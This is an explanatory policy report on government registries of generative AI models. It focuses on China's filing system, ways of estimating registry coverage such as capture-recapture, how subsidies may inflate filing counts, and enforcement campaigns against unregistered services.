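# Government registration of generative AI models: what it covers, what it misses and how the gaps could be closed

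## What a model registry records and how its completeness can be measured

Generative AI models are computer programs trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images, audio or video. Here, a registration regime means a legal duty to give a government information about a model, a service or a developer. China requires companies to file their public services, the European Union requires them to notify it of the largest models, and New York has passed a law requiring the largest developers to register. No existing regime lists every model in the world, and it is hard to say how much each one misses because nobody has a full list to compare it with.

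*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases of frontier models, meaning models near the highest capability of their time. Each entry would contain the developer's legal name and contact details, a unique name for each version, the model's size, the computation and data used to train it, an outline of its design and the results of the developer's own tests. Real registers can contain much less. According to DataGuidance's *China*, the information that China released in April 2024 included a model name, the filing entity, its territory and a registration number. Those fields identify who is responsible for a model but don't describe what it can do.

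### What one entry stands for

A developer trains a model, adapts it into several versions and builds a service, such as a chatbot, on one of them. Other companies then write applications that send requests to that service. A register can list models, versions, services or applications, or only developers, and this choice greatly changes the number of entries.

A registry can list a family of models as one entry or list each model separately. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model behind the original ChatGPT, was published as a family of eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts). By 2024, according to McKernon and colleagues, there were fifty or more models under that name. In China they would probably share one entry. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* examined more than 6,000 Chinese filing records and found that they track families.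 V3 and R1, two quite different models from the company DeepSeek, share a single "DeepSeek" entry, and later versions are mostly not recorded.

The same model can also have several entries. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes separate procedures for filing an algorithm, filing a large model and registering an application that calls a model already filed. One model may therefore appear as an algorithm, as a filed service and once more for every outside company that builds a public application on it. For this reason, as the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color noted, China's published figures don't equal the number of models developed or the number of companies in the business.

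By contrast, registration under New York's law identifies developers but not the systems they use internally, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. A company with thirty models would therefore have one entry.

McKernon and colleagues suggested a compromise in which a developer would register a family of models and describe its most capable version in full. A later version would need a complete new submission if it exceeded the earlier ones by, for example, 20% in size, training data or computation. Otherwise, the developer would report only its name. This would reduce paperwork and still let a regulator count versions, provided that developers grouped their models honestly. To counter the temptation to put every model into one family, all members of a family would have to meet the requirements for the most capable one.

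### Training compute, fine-tuning, open weights and internal deployment

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, performs 10^22 operations, so 10,000 such chips working together would reach 10^26. Lawmakers like this measure because developers can calculate it from their hardware and training time, and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. However, McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard halves every eight to nine months. After three halvings, in a little over two years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^26 operations with about an eighth of that, and a register with a fixed threshold would no longer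 cover the new model.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far fewer examples, to change how it behaves. It turned GPT-3, which could only continue a text, into the conversational ChatGPT. Fine-tuning costs much less than the original training but can have a large effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid techniques meant to make models resist misuse.

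That matters most for models with open weights, or parameters, which anyone can download and run. Other parts of the model may stay closed, as when Meta released the weights of Llama 3 without the training data. Anyone can fine-tune their own copy of the weights, and the original developer has no way to list the resulting models, so a register may include the original model but none of the fine-tuned versions.

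Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development because the system is already doing work, such as writing the company's code, but only inside the organisation that made it. Some of these models are later released to the public, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) observes that others never leave the provider. Whether a law covers them can depend on the meaning of "deploy". In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and Pistillo (2025) found that in most of the cases they examined, the word could mean more than public or commercial release.

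### Why a model may be missing

A model may be missing from a public register because the law does not cover it. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures on generative AI services, excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory there that keeps its best model in-house therefore breaks no filing rule. In other jurisdictions, the model may fall below a compute threshold.

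The developer may also have failed to register a model that the law does cover, perhaps because it did not know of the duty or preferred to avoid the work and the attention. To address this risk, McKernon and colleagues proposed fines and a rule that business customers check a model's registration before using it.

The government may also have the information and not publish it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public documents from the private periodic reports that newer rules in California, New York and the European Union require. If a model is described only in such a report, the regulator knows about it but the public does not.

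From outside, the three cases look identical. The remedies have little in common: a legislature would have to widen the law, an agency would have to enforce it, or the government would have to open its files. It therefore helps to keep separate fractions. The legal scope is the set of models, services or developers that a law obliges to register. Counting in models:

- legal scope as a share = models the law covers ÷ all existing models
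- compliance coverage = covered models that have registered ÷ models the law covers
- total coverage = all registered models ÷ all existing models

If only covered models register, total coverage is the share of models the law covers multiplied by the share of covered models that are registered. For example, if a country has 1,000 models, the law covers 250 of them and developers have registered 200 of those, compliance coverage is 80% but total coverage is 20%. If the government publishes only 50 of the 200 entries, an outsider who mistakes the public list for the whole register will calculate compliance coverage as 20% (50 of 250) and blame developers for entries the government didn't publish.

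### Estimating the total from two lists

The numerators are easy for the regulator to get, but the denominators are not, because nobody has counted the models that went unreported. The Danish scientist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen faced a similar problem in the 1890s, when he estimated the number of plaice in a fjord because he could not count them all. The method that descends from his work, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate or capture-recapture, is now also used to check official records. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of Norwegian registers, used it to estimate how many deaths at work the authorities had missed.

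The method needs two lists drawn from the same population. Say that a register contains *a* models, an independent list contains *b*, and *m* models are on both. If being on one list makes a model neither more nor less likely to be on the other, then the independent list works like a random sample, and the share of it that appears in the register should be about the same as the register's share of everything. In symbols, m / b = a / N, where N is the unknown total. Rearranged:

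N = a × b / m

Suppose the register holds 200 models, a researcher compiles a separate list of 100, and 80 are on both. The estimated total number of models, N, is then 200 × 100 / 80 = 250, and the register's estimated coverage is 200 / 250, or 80%. The two lists together contain 220 different models, so the estimate implies that another 30 are on neither.

| | On the independent list | Not on the independent list | Total |
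|---|---|---|---|
| In the register | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not in the register | 20 | 30 (estimated) | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 250 |

The kind of coverage that the 80% measures depends on which models are on the researcher's list. If the list contains only models that the law covers, the 80% is an estimate of compliance coverage and gives no information about models outside the law.

The arithmetic also assumes that both lists count the same thing over the same period and that the researcher recognises every match. AI models can be hard to match, for example when the register uses family names and the researcher's list uses version names. If the researcher finds only 64 of the 80 matches, the estimated total rises to about 312 and estimated coverage falls to 64%, even though actual registration has not changed.

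### When both lists miss the same models

Independence between the lists is the harder condition to meet. *Legionnaires’ disease*, a study of case reporting in the Belgian region of Wallonia, compared official notifications with a list from microbiologists. The microbiologists also had a duty to notify, so a case on one list was more likely to be on the other. This positive dependence inflates the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low and the register look more complete than it is.

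Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI. In *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on recent filings, the Cyberspace Administration of China tells providers of live applications to display the model's name and its filing or registration number. A researcher who compiled a list from those numbers would find nearly all of them in the register and conclude that coverage was close to 100%.

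Two lists can also be dependent without any connection between them, because some models are more conspicuous than others. For example, the register might have 90 of 100 models from large companies and 90 of 300 from small ones, while the independent list has 80 and 30, with overlaps of 72 and 9. For the two groups combined, the formula gives 180 × 110 / 81, or about 244 models, when there are 400. Estimated coverage is therefore 74%, while true coverage is 45%. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct totals, 90 × 80 / 72 = 100 and 90 × 30 / 9 = 300. More elaborate methods build on the same idea. The method in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) requires only that some known pair of lists be independent among individuals with the same recorded characteristics.

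This remedy does not work for private models. If the example of 250 models also included 750 that their developers use only in-house, neither list would change, because the law does not require anyone to register those models and outside researchers cannot see them. The formula would still give 250, so the register would seem to hold 80% of all models when it holds 20%. Treating private models as a separate group does not help, because that group has no entries on either list and the formula becomes zero times zero divided by zero.

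*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease statistics, recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether two are dependent always requires another. That is good advice for public models, but a third list drawn from app stores or public rankings would also miss the private ones. A list based on leaks might include a few private models and so prove that they exist, but without any overlap with the other lists, it could not be used to estimate a total.

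*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) treats the individuals on no list as missing data. Any estimate of their number rests on an assumption about how they relate to the observed ones, and the observed data cannot test that assumption. Two statistical models can fit the lists equally well and give very different totals. In the example, 30 and 780 missing AI models are both consistent with the same 220 observed. Where no assumption can be justified, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against making any estimate. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) likewise warns that irreparably dependent lists cannot be used to determine the size of the population. This seems to me to apply to private models, or at least nobody has yet offered an assumption that would justify an estimate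 of their number.

A published count of entries gives only *a*. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026, but without the number that should have filed or registered, those figures are compatible with almost any level of compliance. A rising count does not show that compliance is improving, either. If a register grows from 200 models to 240 while the number that the law covers rises from 250 to 400, compliance coverage falls from 80% to 60%.

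## China: what the filing system covers and what it leaves out

China's filing system began with recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products that a person sees online. The regulation on these algorithms, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, took effect in March 2022 and focused largely on how they spread information. When chatbots arrived, the regulator kept this system and added a stricter one. Both systems cover services that could influence the Chinese public, so the records include thousands of minor tools but leave out AI that companies, laboratories and the armed forces use only internally.

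### From recommendation algorithms to generative AI

Article 24 of the 2022 regulation requires a provider to submit, within ten working days of launch, its name, the form and field of its service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to publish. Article 27 also requires a security assessment. Both articles apply only to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* is the source of this translation. It was written by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

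The phrase describes a service that can shape what people think or bring them together to act. It sets no minimum number of users, model size or amount of training compute, which leaves officials a lot of discretion. Bit Wise found that officials generally apply it to all generative AI that the public can use, whether through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to a model. Anecdotes from people in the industry suggest that officials also apply it to some products meant only for businesses.

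A second regulation, issued in late 2022, covers "deep synthesis", a category that largely overlaps with generative AI. Its Article 19 extends the filing duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. According to the law firm Han Kun (2023), this means that both the company that runs an application and the company that supplies its model must file. Baidu has two filings for its ERNIE model, one as the provider of a consumer app and website and one as the technical supporter of products for business customers.

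The Interim Measures on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 uses the same trigger and requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 procedure. Although the written rules had changed little, in practice the regulator created a second, much harder procedure for generative AI, and Chinese lawyers began to speak of a "dual" system. One of them told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

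English-language sources often call all of these procedures "registration". Here, "algorithm filing" means the original 2022 procedure. "Filing" (*bei'an*) alone means the newer national procedure for public generative AI services that run on the provider's own model, a fine-tuned model or a self-hosted model. "Application registration" (*dengji*) means the lighter, local procedure for applications that call a model already filed.

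### Who files, who registers and who does neither

Whether a company must file or register depends on whom it serves and whose model it uses, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a lawyers' guide from August 2026. A company normally needs to do neither if its staff use a chatbot to translate documents, or if it runs a question-answering tool only for its employees. If it builds a public app on a model that the supplier has already filed, it must still register the app. If it offers the public a model it trained itself, or an unfiled open-source model that it runs on its own servers, it must normally file.

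Fine-tuning makes the boundary less clear. A company can normally write prompts for a filed model, connect it to a collection of documents or fix the format of its answers without a new filing. Substantial further training may require one if it gives the company control of what is effectively a separate model. No public rule specifies how much training requires a new filing. The lawyers suggest looking at whether the weights have changed, whether the model's abilities have changed substantially and who controls the model. Two companies that have adapted the same model in similar ways might therefore decide differently, with one filing and the other registering.

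The rule on open-source models also means that if a laboratory releases a model's weights but runs no public service in China, the model may enter the register only through the companies that host it, under the names of their services.

### How a company completes a filing

Companies typically start with the algorithm filing. The regulator first checks the company's identity. The company then submits a signed undertaking, an account of how it manages algorithm security, a self-assessment and the text to be published, according to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide. Bit Wise's sources described this stage as relatively easy and largely a formality.

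The regulator learns more from the filings than the public does. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the online system's user manual and found that a company had to name every training dataset and its source, and disclose whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information. The public usually got a single page of short answers. The social media company Weibo, for example, described its "hot search" ranking as the sum of search, discussion and sharing popularity, multiplied by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could have guessed this. They also concluded that the government did not appear to get direct access to the algorithms or their code.

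For most public generative AI products, a second stage gives officials access to the model itself. The Guangzhou guide sets out the steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the internet regulator and receives a filing form.
2. It assesses its own model and prepares a safety report, a user agreement, a privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
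3. It sends these documents to the provincial office together with test accounts.
4. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If they are not satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model in line with their comments, then submits again.
5. The national office carries out its own review of the documents and the model. If the model passes, the company receives a filing number. If not, it has to file again.
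6. The regulator publishes the entry.

The company must supply some test accounts with its additional moderation switched on and others with it switched off. Officials can therefore check whether the model itself avoids a forbidden answer or a separate filter blocks it.

The government has not published what officials test for. Bit Wise spoke to several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, and all of them agreed that content control would be the top priority. The Interim Measures require chatbots' answers to reflect "core socialist values". The lawyers disagreed about who does the testing. Some thought that provincial offices ran their own tests, others that these offices only forwarded documents, and some believed that the regulator had outside agencies do the testing. The Guangzhou guide calls for technical tests at both the provincial and national levels, but other provinces may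 work differently.

The correction step can involve several rounds of fine-tuning. According to Qian, the whole review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a service that uses an existing one. Those seeking application registration submit much of the same material but not the safety assessment report.

### Registration or licensing

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, writes that many AI companies now only have to register their security assessments with local offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, co-author of the study of the user manual, says regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

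Whether filing works as a registration or a licence affects what it means for a service to be missing from the list. If it is a registration, a company can launch first and report afterwards, so a missing service may have just launched or may be breaking the rules. If it is a licence, the missing services also include finished products that the regulator is keeping offline. Counting these as evasion would be a mistake, because their developers have complied with the law.

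The wording of the 2022 regulation supports Zhang's view, since a deadline of ten working days after launch makes no sense for a licence. But the procedure that lawyers described to Bit Wise supports Sheehan's, because officials test a product before the public can use it and can keep it offline until the developer has changed it. One lawyer said a company can hardly fail, because if it does not pass, it adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time, but nobody outside the government can count them because it publishes only successful filings.

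Apple's experience in China is further evidence for Sheehan's view. In March 2026 a software fault allowed some iPhone and iPad users there to turn on Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that run on the device. Apple quickly fixed the fault, and Ma (2026), in *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*, reported that the features remained unavailable in the country "pending regulatory approval". Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed its filing on 8 July. The state-run newspaper Global Times explained that filing must come before a service reaches the public, and quoted an analyst who cautioned that it did not mean an immediate launch. This is only one case, and officials may examine a large American company more closely than a local start-up. Still, Apple was waiting for permission, which it would not have needed if it only had to notify the authorities.

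Sheehan's description fits the evidence better for services that run on their own models, while Zhang's fits the algorithm filing and perhaps some application registrations. This may have changed since 2024. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling with the number of filings and was considering limiting the full procedure to high-risk models. In August 2024 the regulator's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process" and reduce companies' costs. If officials did speed up their reviews, some of the later growth in the register would reflect faster processing rather than more AI services.

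### What the official totals count

The register has grown quickly from the 64 services it held in December 2023 (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). Companies completed 238 more filings in 2024 (MLex, *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024*, 2025) and another 446 in 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The mid-2026 figures below come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), which reports on one of the regulator's notices.

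| Date | Filed services | Registered applications | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not given | Cui |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 | MLex |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

On average, companies completed about 20 filings a month in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026. Application registrations have recently grown faster, from 330 in all of 2025 to 520 in the first ten months of 2026. Part of that increase may come from a national enforcement campaign that began in April 2026 and targeted unregistered services.

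None of these figures is a count of models, because registered applications call models that someone has already filed, and a filed service may also use another company's model that has its own entry. Apple Intelligence is one such service. Alibaba told Global Times that its Qwen model would be integrated into Apple's features for users in China, and Qwen is also in the register under its own name.

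Including the older algorithm filings raises the total but makes it even less useful as a count of models. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined the two sets of records in April 2025 and found 3,739 entries, of which 3,234 were deep synthesis algorithms and 505 came from the newer generative AI system. The 505 probably include registered applications as well as filed services, because the official total for both was 407 at the end of 2024. The entries contained 2,353 different company names, which Trivium estimated to represent roughly 2,000 companies after a rough allowance for subsidiaries. Trivium also warned of a few duplicates.

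A company's number of entries depends heavily on how many products and subsidiaries it has. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66, including an algorithm that generates dance videos and another that writes the minutes of video calls. DeepSeek had three. The words "large model" appeared in 971 records. Trivium China's analyst suspected that most of these records were for lightly fine-tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Meta's Llama, but the public records do not identify the model behind each tool.

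The totals also appear to include services that may have closed. Article 17 provides for companies to cancel their filings, but the running total has recently risen by exactly the number of new filings. Mondaq's guide gives 868 filed services at the end of April 2026. The regulator then added 120 in May and June to reach 988, 124 in July and August (Yicai, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026) to reach 1,112, and 133 in September and October to reach 1,245. Either no company cancelled a filing in those six months or the regulator does not subtract cancellations.

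In July 2026 the regulator published its first filings for services designed for smartphones. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) listed the makers as Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia. Three more followed in September, from Honor, Xiaomi and the AI company StepFun, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). These filings show that the system can cover AI that runs on a person's device as well as AI that runs on a company's servers. Xiaomi appears in both groups, so there are more services than companies.

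### Missing versions, late entries and private use

Qian used the filing records up to November 2025 mainly to study who develops AI in China, what kinds they develop and where. She combined the deep synthesis records with those from the generative AI system and left out recommendation algorithms and other technology that does not generate content. She acknowledged that the data still contain gaps and errors.

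Qian's first caveat is that each entry covers a family of models, so many of the leading developers' 2025 releases don't appear separately. DeepSeek released R1, V3.1 and V3.2 that year, Alibaba released several kinds of Qwen-3, and Moonshot AI released new versions of Kimi, but the register lists all of these under three entries: DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The regulator had intended the deep synthesis filings to track updates, but only a few developers refiled updated models, all of them between 2022 and 2023. Qian also saw new filings from leading developers slow down in 2025, even though those companies were competing fiercely to improve their existing models, so a reader who used new entries to measure technical progress would have concluded that development was slowing.

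The regulator's latest notice suggests that little has changed. For September and October 2026 it reported 133 new filings and one change to an existing filing, when the register already held 1,112 services. The notice does not identify the service or explain what changed, so the change may not have involved a new model version. Companies do sometimes go back to the regulator when a service expands. According to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), Apple had completed a filing by 9 November to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops. Extending a service to new kinds of device is different from reporting a new version of the model.

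Qian also estimates that, because of the review, dates in the register are usually about three months behind the actual development or deployment. This delay matters most for following the industry when the technology is changing fastest. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, filings of services that used existing models rose about three months later, and filings of newly developed models rose about six months later. She considers this consistent with companies rushing to adopt or match R1 and then waiting for approval.

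The register leaves out private use because Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes it. Under this exclusion, Qian lists companies' internal systems, non-public research such as military work, and operations overseas. She adds that the register omits specialised products that a developer builds for a single business customer, so it understates how much of the industry's work is for other companies.

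The Chinese government may know more about overseas use than the register shows. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, AI agents and computing clusters. The controls would also apply to companies that deploy models containing restricted technology abroad. A week later, a social media account run by the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed a registration procedure and then released models as open source and licensed them overseas, according to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. The procedure is part of export control, not the Interim Measures. Through it, the government could learn about models that the list of public services leaves out, but only from companies that export.

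### How subsidies may inflate the count

Many local governments pay companies for completed filings. Qian found dozens of cities in the five leading provinces and municipalities that offered one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The largest reward is more than the roughly $535,000 that MiniMax reported spending to rent the computing resources to train its M1 model.

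Local officials have their own reasons to want more filings. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) presents the city's 200-plus filed models, 30% of the national total, as an achievement. Many local governments use such figures as a sign of innovation, according to Qian.

Rewarding companies for each filing can increase the number of entries. Suppose a company has three products built on one fine-tuned model and its city pays 1 million yuan per filing. The company would receive 1 million yuan for a single combined filing but 3 million if officials accepted three. A company that could have registered an application might also fine-tune a model to qualify for the larger reward for filing. If a company moved to a more generous city, the local totals would change but the national total would not.

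Nobody knows how often any of this happens. Qian says only that some entries may be "geographic arbitrage", meaning that companies file wherever the incentives are best. She found that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang accounted for more than 80% of development and deployment. But those places also have much of the country's money and technical talent, so the concentration alone doesn't show that subsidies produced extra filings.

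Subsidies could also make the register more complete, because a small company that might have ignored the rules has a reason to file if the subsidy exceeds the cost of filing. Such filings improve compliance, whereas splitting one product into three only adds entries. The official totals include both kinds of filing.

### The 36Kr estimate

Only one published estimate seems to compare Chinese filings with a wider count of models. In May 2024, the technology news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, of which only around 45% had completed a filing, according to Bit Wise. Academic research institutions had developed 60 of the 305.

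The filed share works out to about 137 models, which fits the official figures. Filed services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 188 in August 2024, and assuming steady growth, there would have been roughly 140 in May 2024. This supports 36Kr's count of filings but doesn't confirm its total of 305 models, which would be too low if 36Kr missed obscure or private ones.

The 55% of models that were not filed were not necessarily illegal, because many academic models may never have been meant for the public and so did not have to be filed. If none of the 60 academic models was filed, then 137 of the other 245 models were, or about 56%. That is the highest possible share for non-academic models on 36Kr's numbers, because every filed academic model lowers it. If 10 academic models were filed, for example, the share would be 127 out of 245, or about 52%. Some universities do file their models. Qian's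 records include CivilGPT, a civil engineering model from Tongji University, although she does not give its filing date.

Compliance coverage could still have been higher than 56%, because companies also have models that the public can't use, and the law doesn't cover those. No published figure shows how many there were. If, for example, 50 of the 245 non-academic models had been unfiled and purely internal, the law would have covered at most 195, and 137 filings would have meant coverage of at least 70%. Other unfiled models may have been waiting for approval, which in May 2024 could take months.

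These percentages date from when the register was about a ninth of its present size, so they are of historical interest and are a poor guide to 2026. Nobody appears to have published a later estimate of the filed share, and the nearest substitute is a larger count of models. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reported a World Artificial Intelligence Conference figure of 1,509 models released by China by July 2025. At the end of June, the register held 439 filed services, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). Dividing the number of filed services by the number of released models gives 29%.

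The 45% and 29% figures measure different things, so they do not show a fall. The conference counted releases, which may include several versions of one model and models that never became public services in China. If each model family had three releases on average, the 1,509 releases would represent about 503 families. If each of the 439 filings also covered a different family, the filed share would be 87%. Readers cannot tell how many of the conference's models needed a filing without the list behind its figure.

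## China: how unregistered public services are found

The Cyberspace Administration of China looks for unregistered AI services mainly through its *Qinglang* ("clear and bright") campaigns, months-long drives against particular kinds of online misconduct. Two of these campaigns, in 2025 and 2026, focused on AI. The regulator published only totals that combine failure to file with many other offences, so the results don't show how many public services operate outside the register.

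### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The earlier campaign began on 30 April 2025, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). By 20 June, officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. These included web applications, AI agents and mini-programs (small programs that run inside a larger app such as WeChat), according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Unfiled models were among the targets of this first phase, according to a review of the year published by Mondaq, but Xinhua's account of the results describes a campaign against face-swapping, voice-cloning and missing labels on AI-generated content.

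The regulator announced the next campaign, planned to last four months, on 30 April 2026. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists seven targets for the first phase: failure to file or register, weak security and moderation, unsafe training data, deliberate poisoning of data, missing labels, illegal uses of AI, and poor safety management of open-source models. On 6 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported that officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. Its statement lists failure to file or register first among the targets but doesn't include the number of products dealt with for that reason.

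The second phase focused on content, such as disinformation, impersonation and material harmful to children. In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported action against more than 2,400 websites and apps in this phase, again without a breakdown by offence. It described seven groups of example cases, none of which involved a failure to file.

It isn't clear what the totals count. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026) says the authorities "removed" the 14,000 products, but the Chinese word, *chuzhi* (处置), means "dealt with" and could include an order to correct a fault. Jiang's *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (2025) gives the 2025 total in violations instead of products, and one product can account for several violations.

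Agents make the totals even harder to interpret. Shanghai took down about 2,700 noncompliant agents between late April and June 2025, according to TechNode. If the national total of 3,500 includes them, they account for about three-quarters of it. An agent can be little more than a character and some instructions added to a platform's own model, so officials could remove thousands of agents without finding any unregistered models.

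At the end of June 2026 the register held 1,586 entries, counting both filed services and registered applications. If all 14,000 products had been separate services that should have registered, only about 10% of the services covered by the law would have done so (1,586 of 15,586). If 5% of the products (700) were services that had failed to file, the share would be 69%, and at 1% it would be 92%. Any services that officials missed would lower all three figures.

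The fourfold increase between the two campaigns doesn't show that evasion increased fourfold. The first phase lasted about 51 days in 2025 and 67 days in 2026, so the daily rate roughly tripled, from about 70 products to about 210. Officials also had seven targets in 2026, up from the six that the National Law Review reports for 2025, and there were probably more AI products to inspect.

The register gives a better hint of the campaign's effect. The regulator's notices, one of them carried by TMTPost and the latest published by the Cyberspace Administration of China itself, give these figures for 2026, with July and August registrations calculated by subtraction:

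| Period | New filings | New application registrations |
|---|---|---|
| May–June | 120 | 68 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 |

Filings barely changed while registrations more than tripled, as one would expect if the campaign had pushed companies to register applications built on filed models. From July to October, there were about 220 more registrations than the May–June rate would have produced, far fewer than the 14,000 products in the official total. But local offices may also have cleared a backlog, or companies may have launched more applications, so some of these 220 may not have been operating illegally before.

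### How officials find unregistered services

Beijing's internet regulator looks for unregistered services through self-checks by platforms, routine inspections, technical screening and the investigation of leads, according to the July statement. Other cities and provinces use similar methods, and some app stores now check filings too.

In a self-check, an organisation asks its own people what AI services they run. A Peking University form from May 2026 has fields for the name of each project's underlying model and its filing number, if it has one. It also records whether the service is open only to its developers, to a department, to the university or to the public. The university could therefore spot a public service that uses an unfiled model. Self-checks work well for finding services run by people who didn't know they had to file, but someone who wants to avoid filing can leave the project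 off the form.

In Guangdong, officials combine technical patrols with human review, company visits and formal interviews. Mondaq's guide describes an unnamed company that had connected its product to a filed model and assumed the supplier's filing was enough. Local inspectors disagreed and told it to complete the required procedure. The company had not hidden anything, and a campaign may find many other providers that misunderstood the rules.

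Inspectors may also find services that have no filing but are not clearly required to have one. The interim measures do not define "the public", as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) points out in *外资企业大模型落地中国*, a guide for foreign companies. Some lawyers think a closed service for a few selected business customers falls outside the rules, while others think a standard product sold to any business may fall within them.

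The regulator has not explained how its technical screening works. Officials could, for example, search for websites that offer chat or image generation and check their names against the register. The July statement mentions "digital fingerprint" comparison at Alibaba, but that technique identifies illegal content rather than the model an app uses.

The public can also report services. For the 2026 campaign, the regulator opened a special section for complaints about AI, and Jiangsu opened its own reporting channel for five kinds of violation. During the 2025 campaign, the social media platforms Xiaohongshu and Bilibili had set up channels for reporting harmful AI content. Users are likely to notice a vulgar image or a cloned voice, but they usually can't tell whether a service has a filing.

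Providers must display their filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product's details page, which makes unregistered services easier to find. Anyone can see if the number is missing or look it up in the published list. However, a provider could copy a genuine number from another service.

App stores can stop an unregistered app before the public downloads it. Huawei has added a special check of generative AI filings and labels to its store's review process. According to the regulator's September statement, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also set strict conditions for admitting apps and retest samples of those already in their stores, though the statement does not mention filing checks by the other three. Store checks let a few companies screen a large number of apps, but they miss services that people reach through a website or an API, and mini-programs that open inside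 another app.

An app store could also help outsiders estimate compliance among its generative AI apps by recording each one at the first check and publishing the share that had a valid filing or registration. Neither of the regulator's 2026 statements includes such a figure. A later check would be less useful because apps that failed the first one would no longer be in the store.

Services hosted abroad need a different response, because officials cannot easily inspect their operators. Under Article 20 of the interim measures, the regulator can ask other organisations to take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules. In practice this can mean blocking public access to the service in China, which leaves it unregistered.

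### What happens to providers that have not filed

Mondaq's review of 2025 found that published penalties mainly concerned content safety and failure to file or register. In July 2024, in one of the clearest filing cases, officials in Chongqing summoned the operators of two websites, 灵象智问AI and 重庆哨兵拓展迷, and ordered them to stop their generative AI services. The sites had completed neither a security assessment nor a filing.

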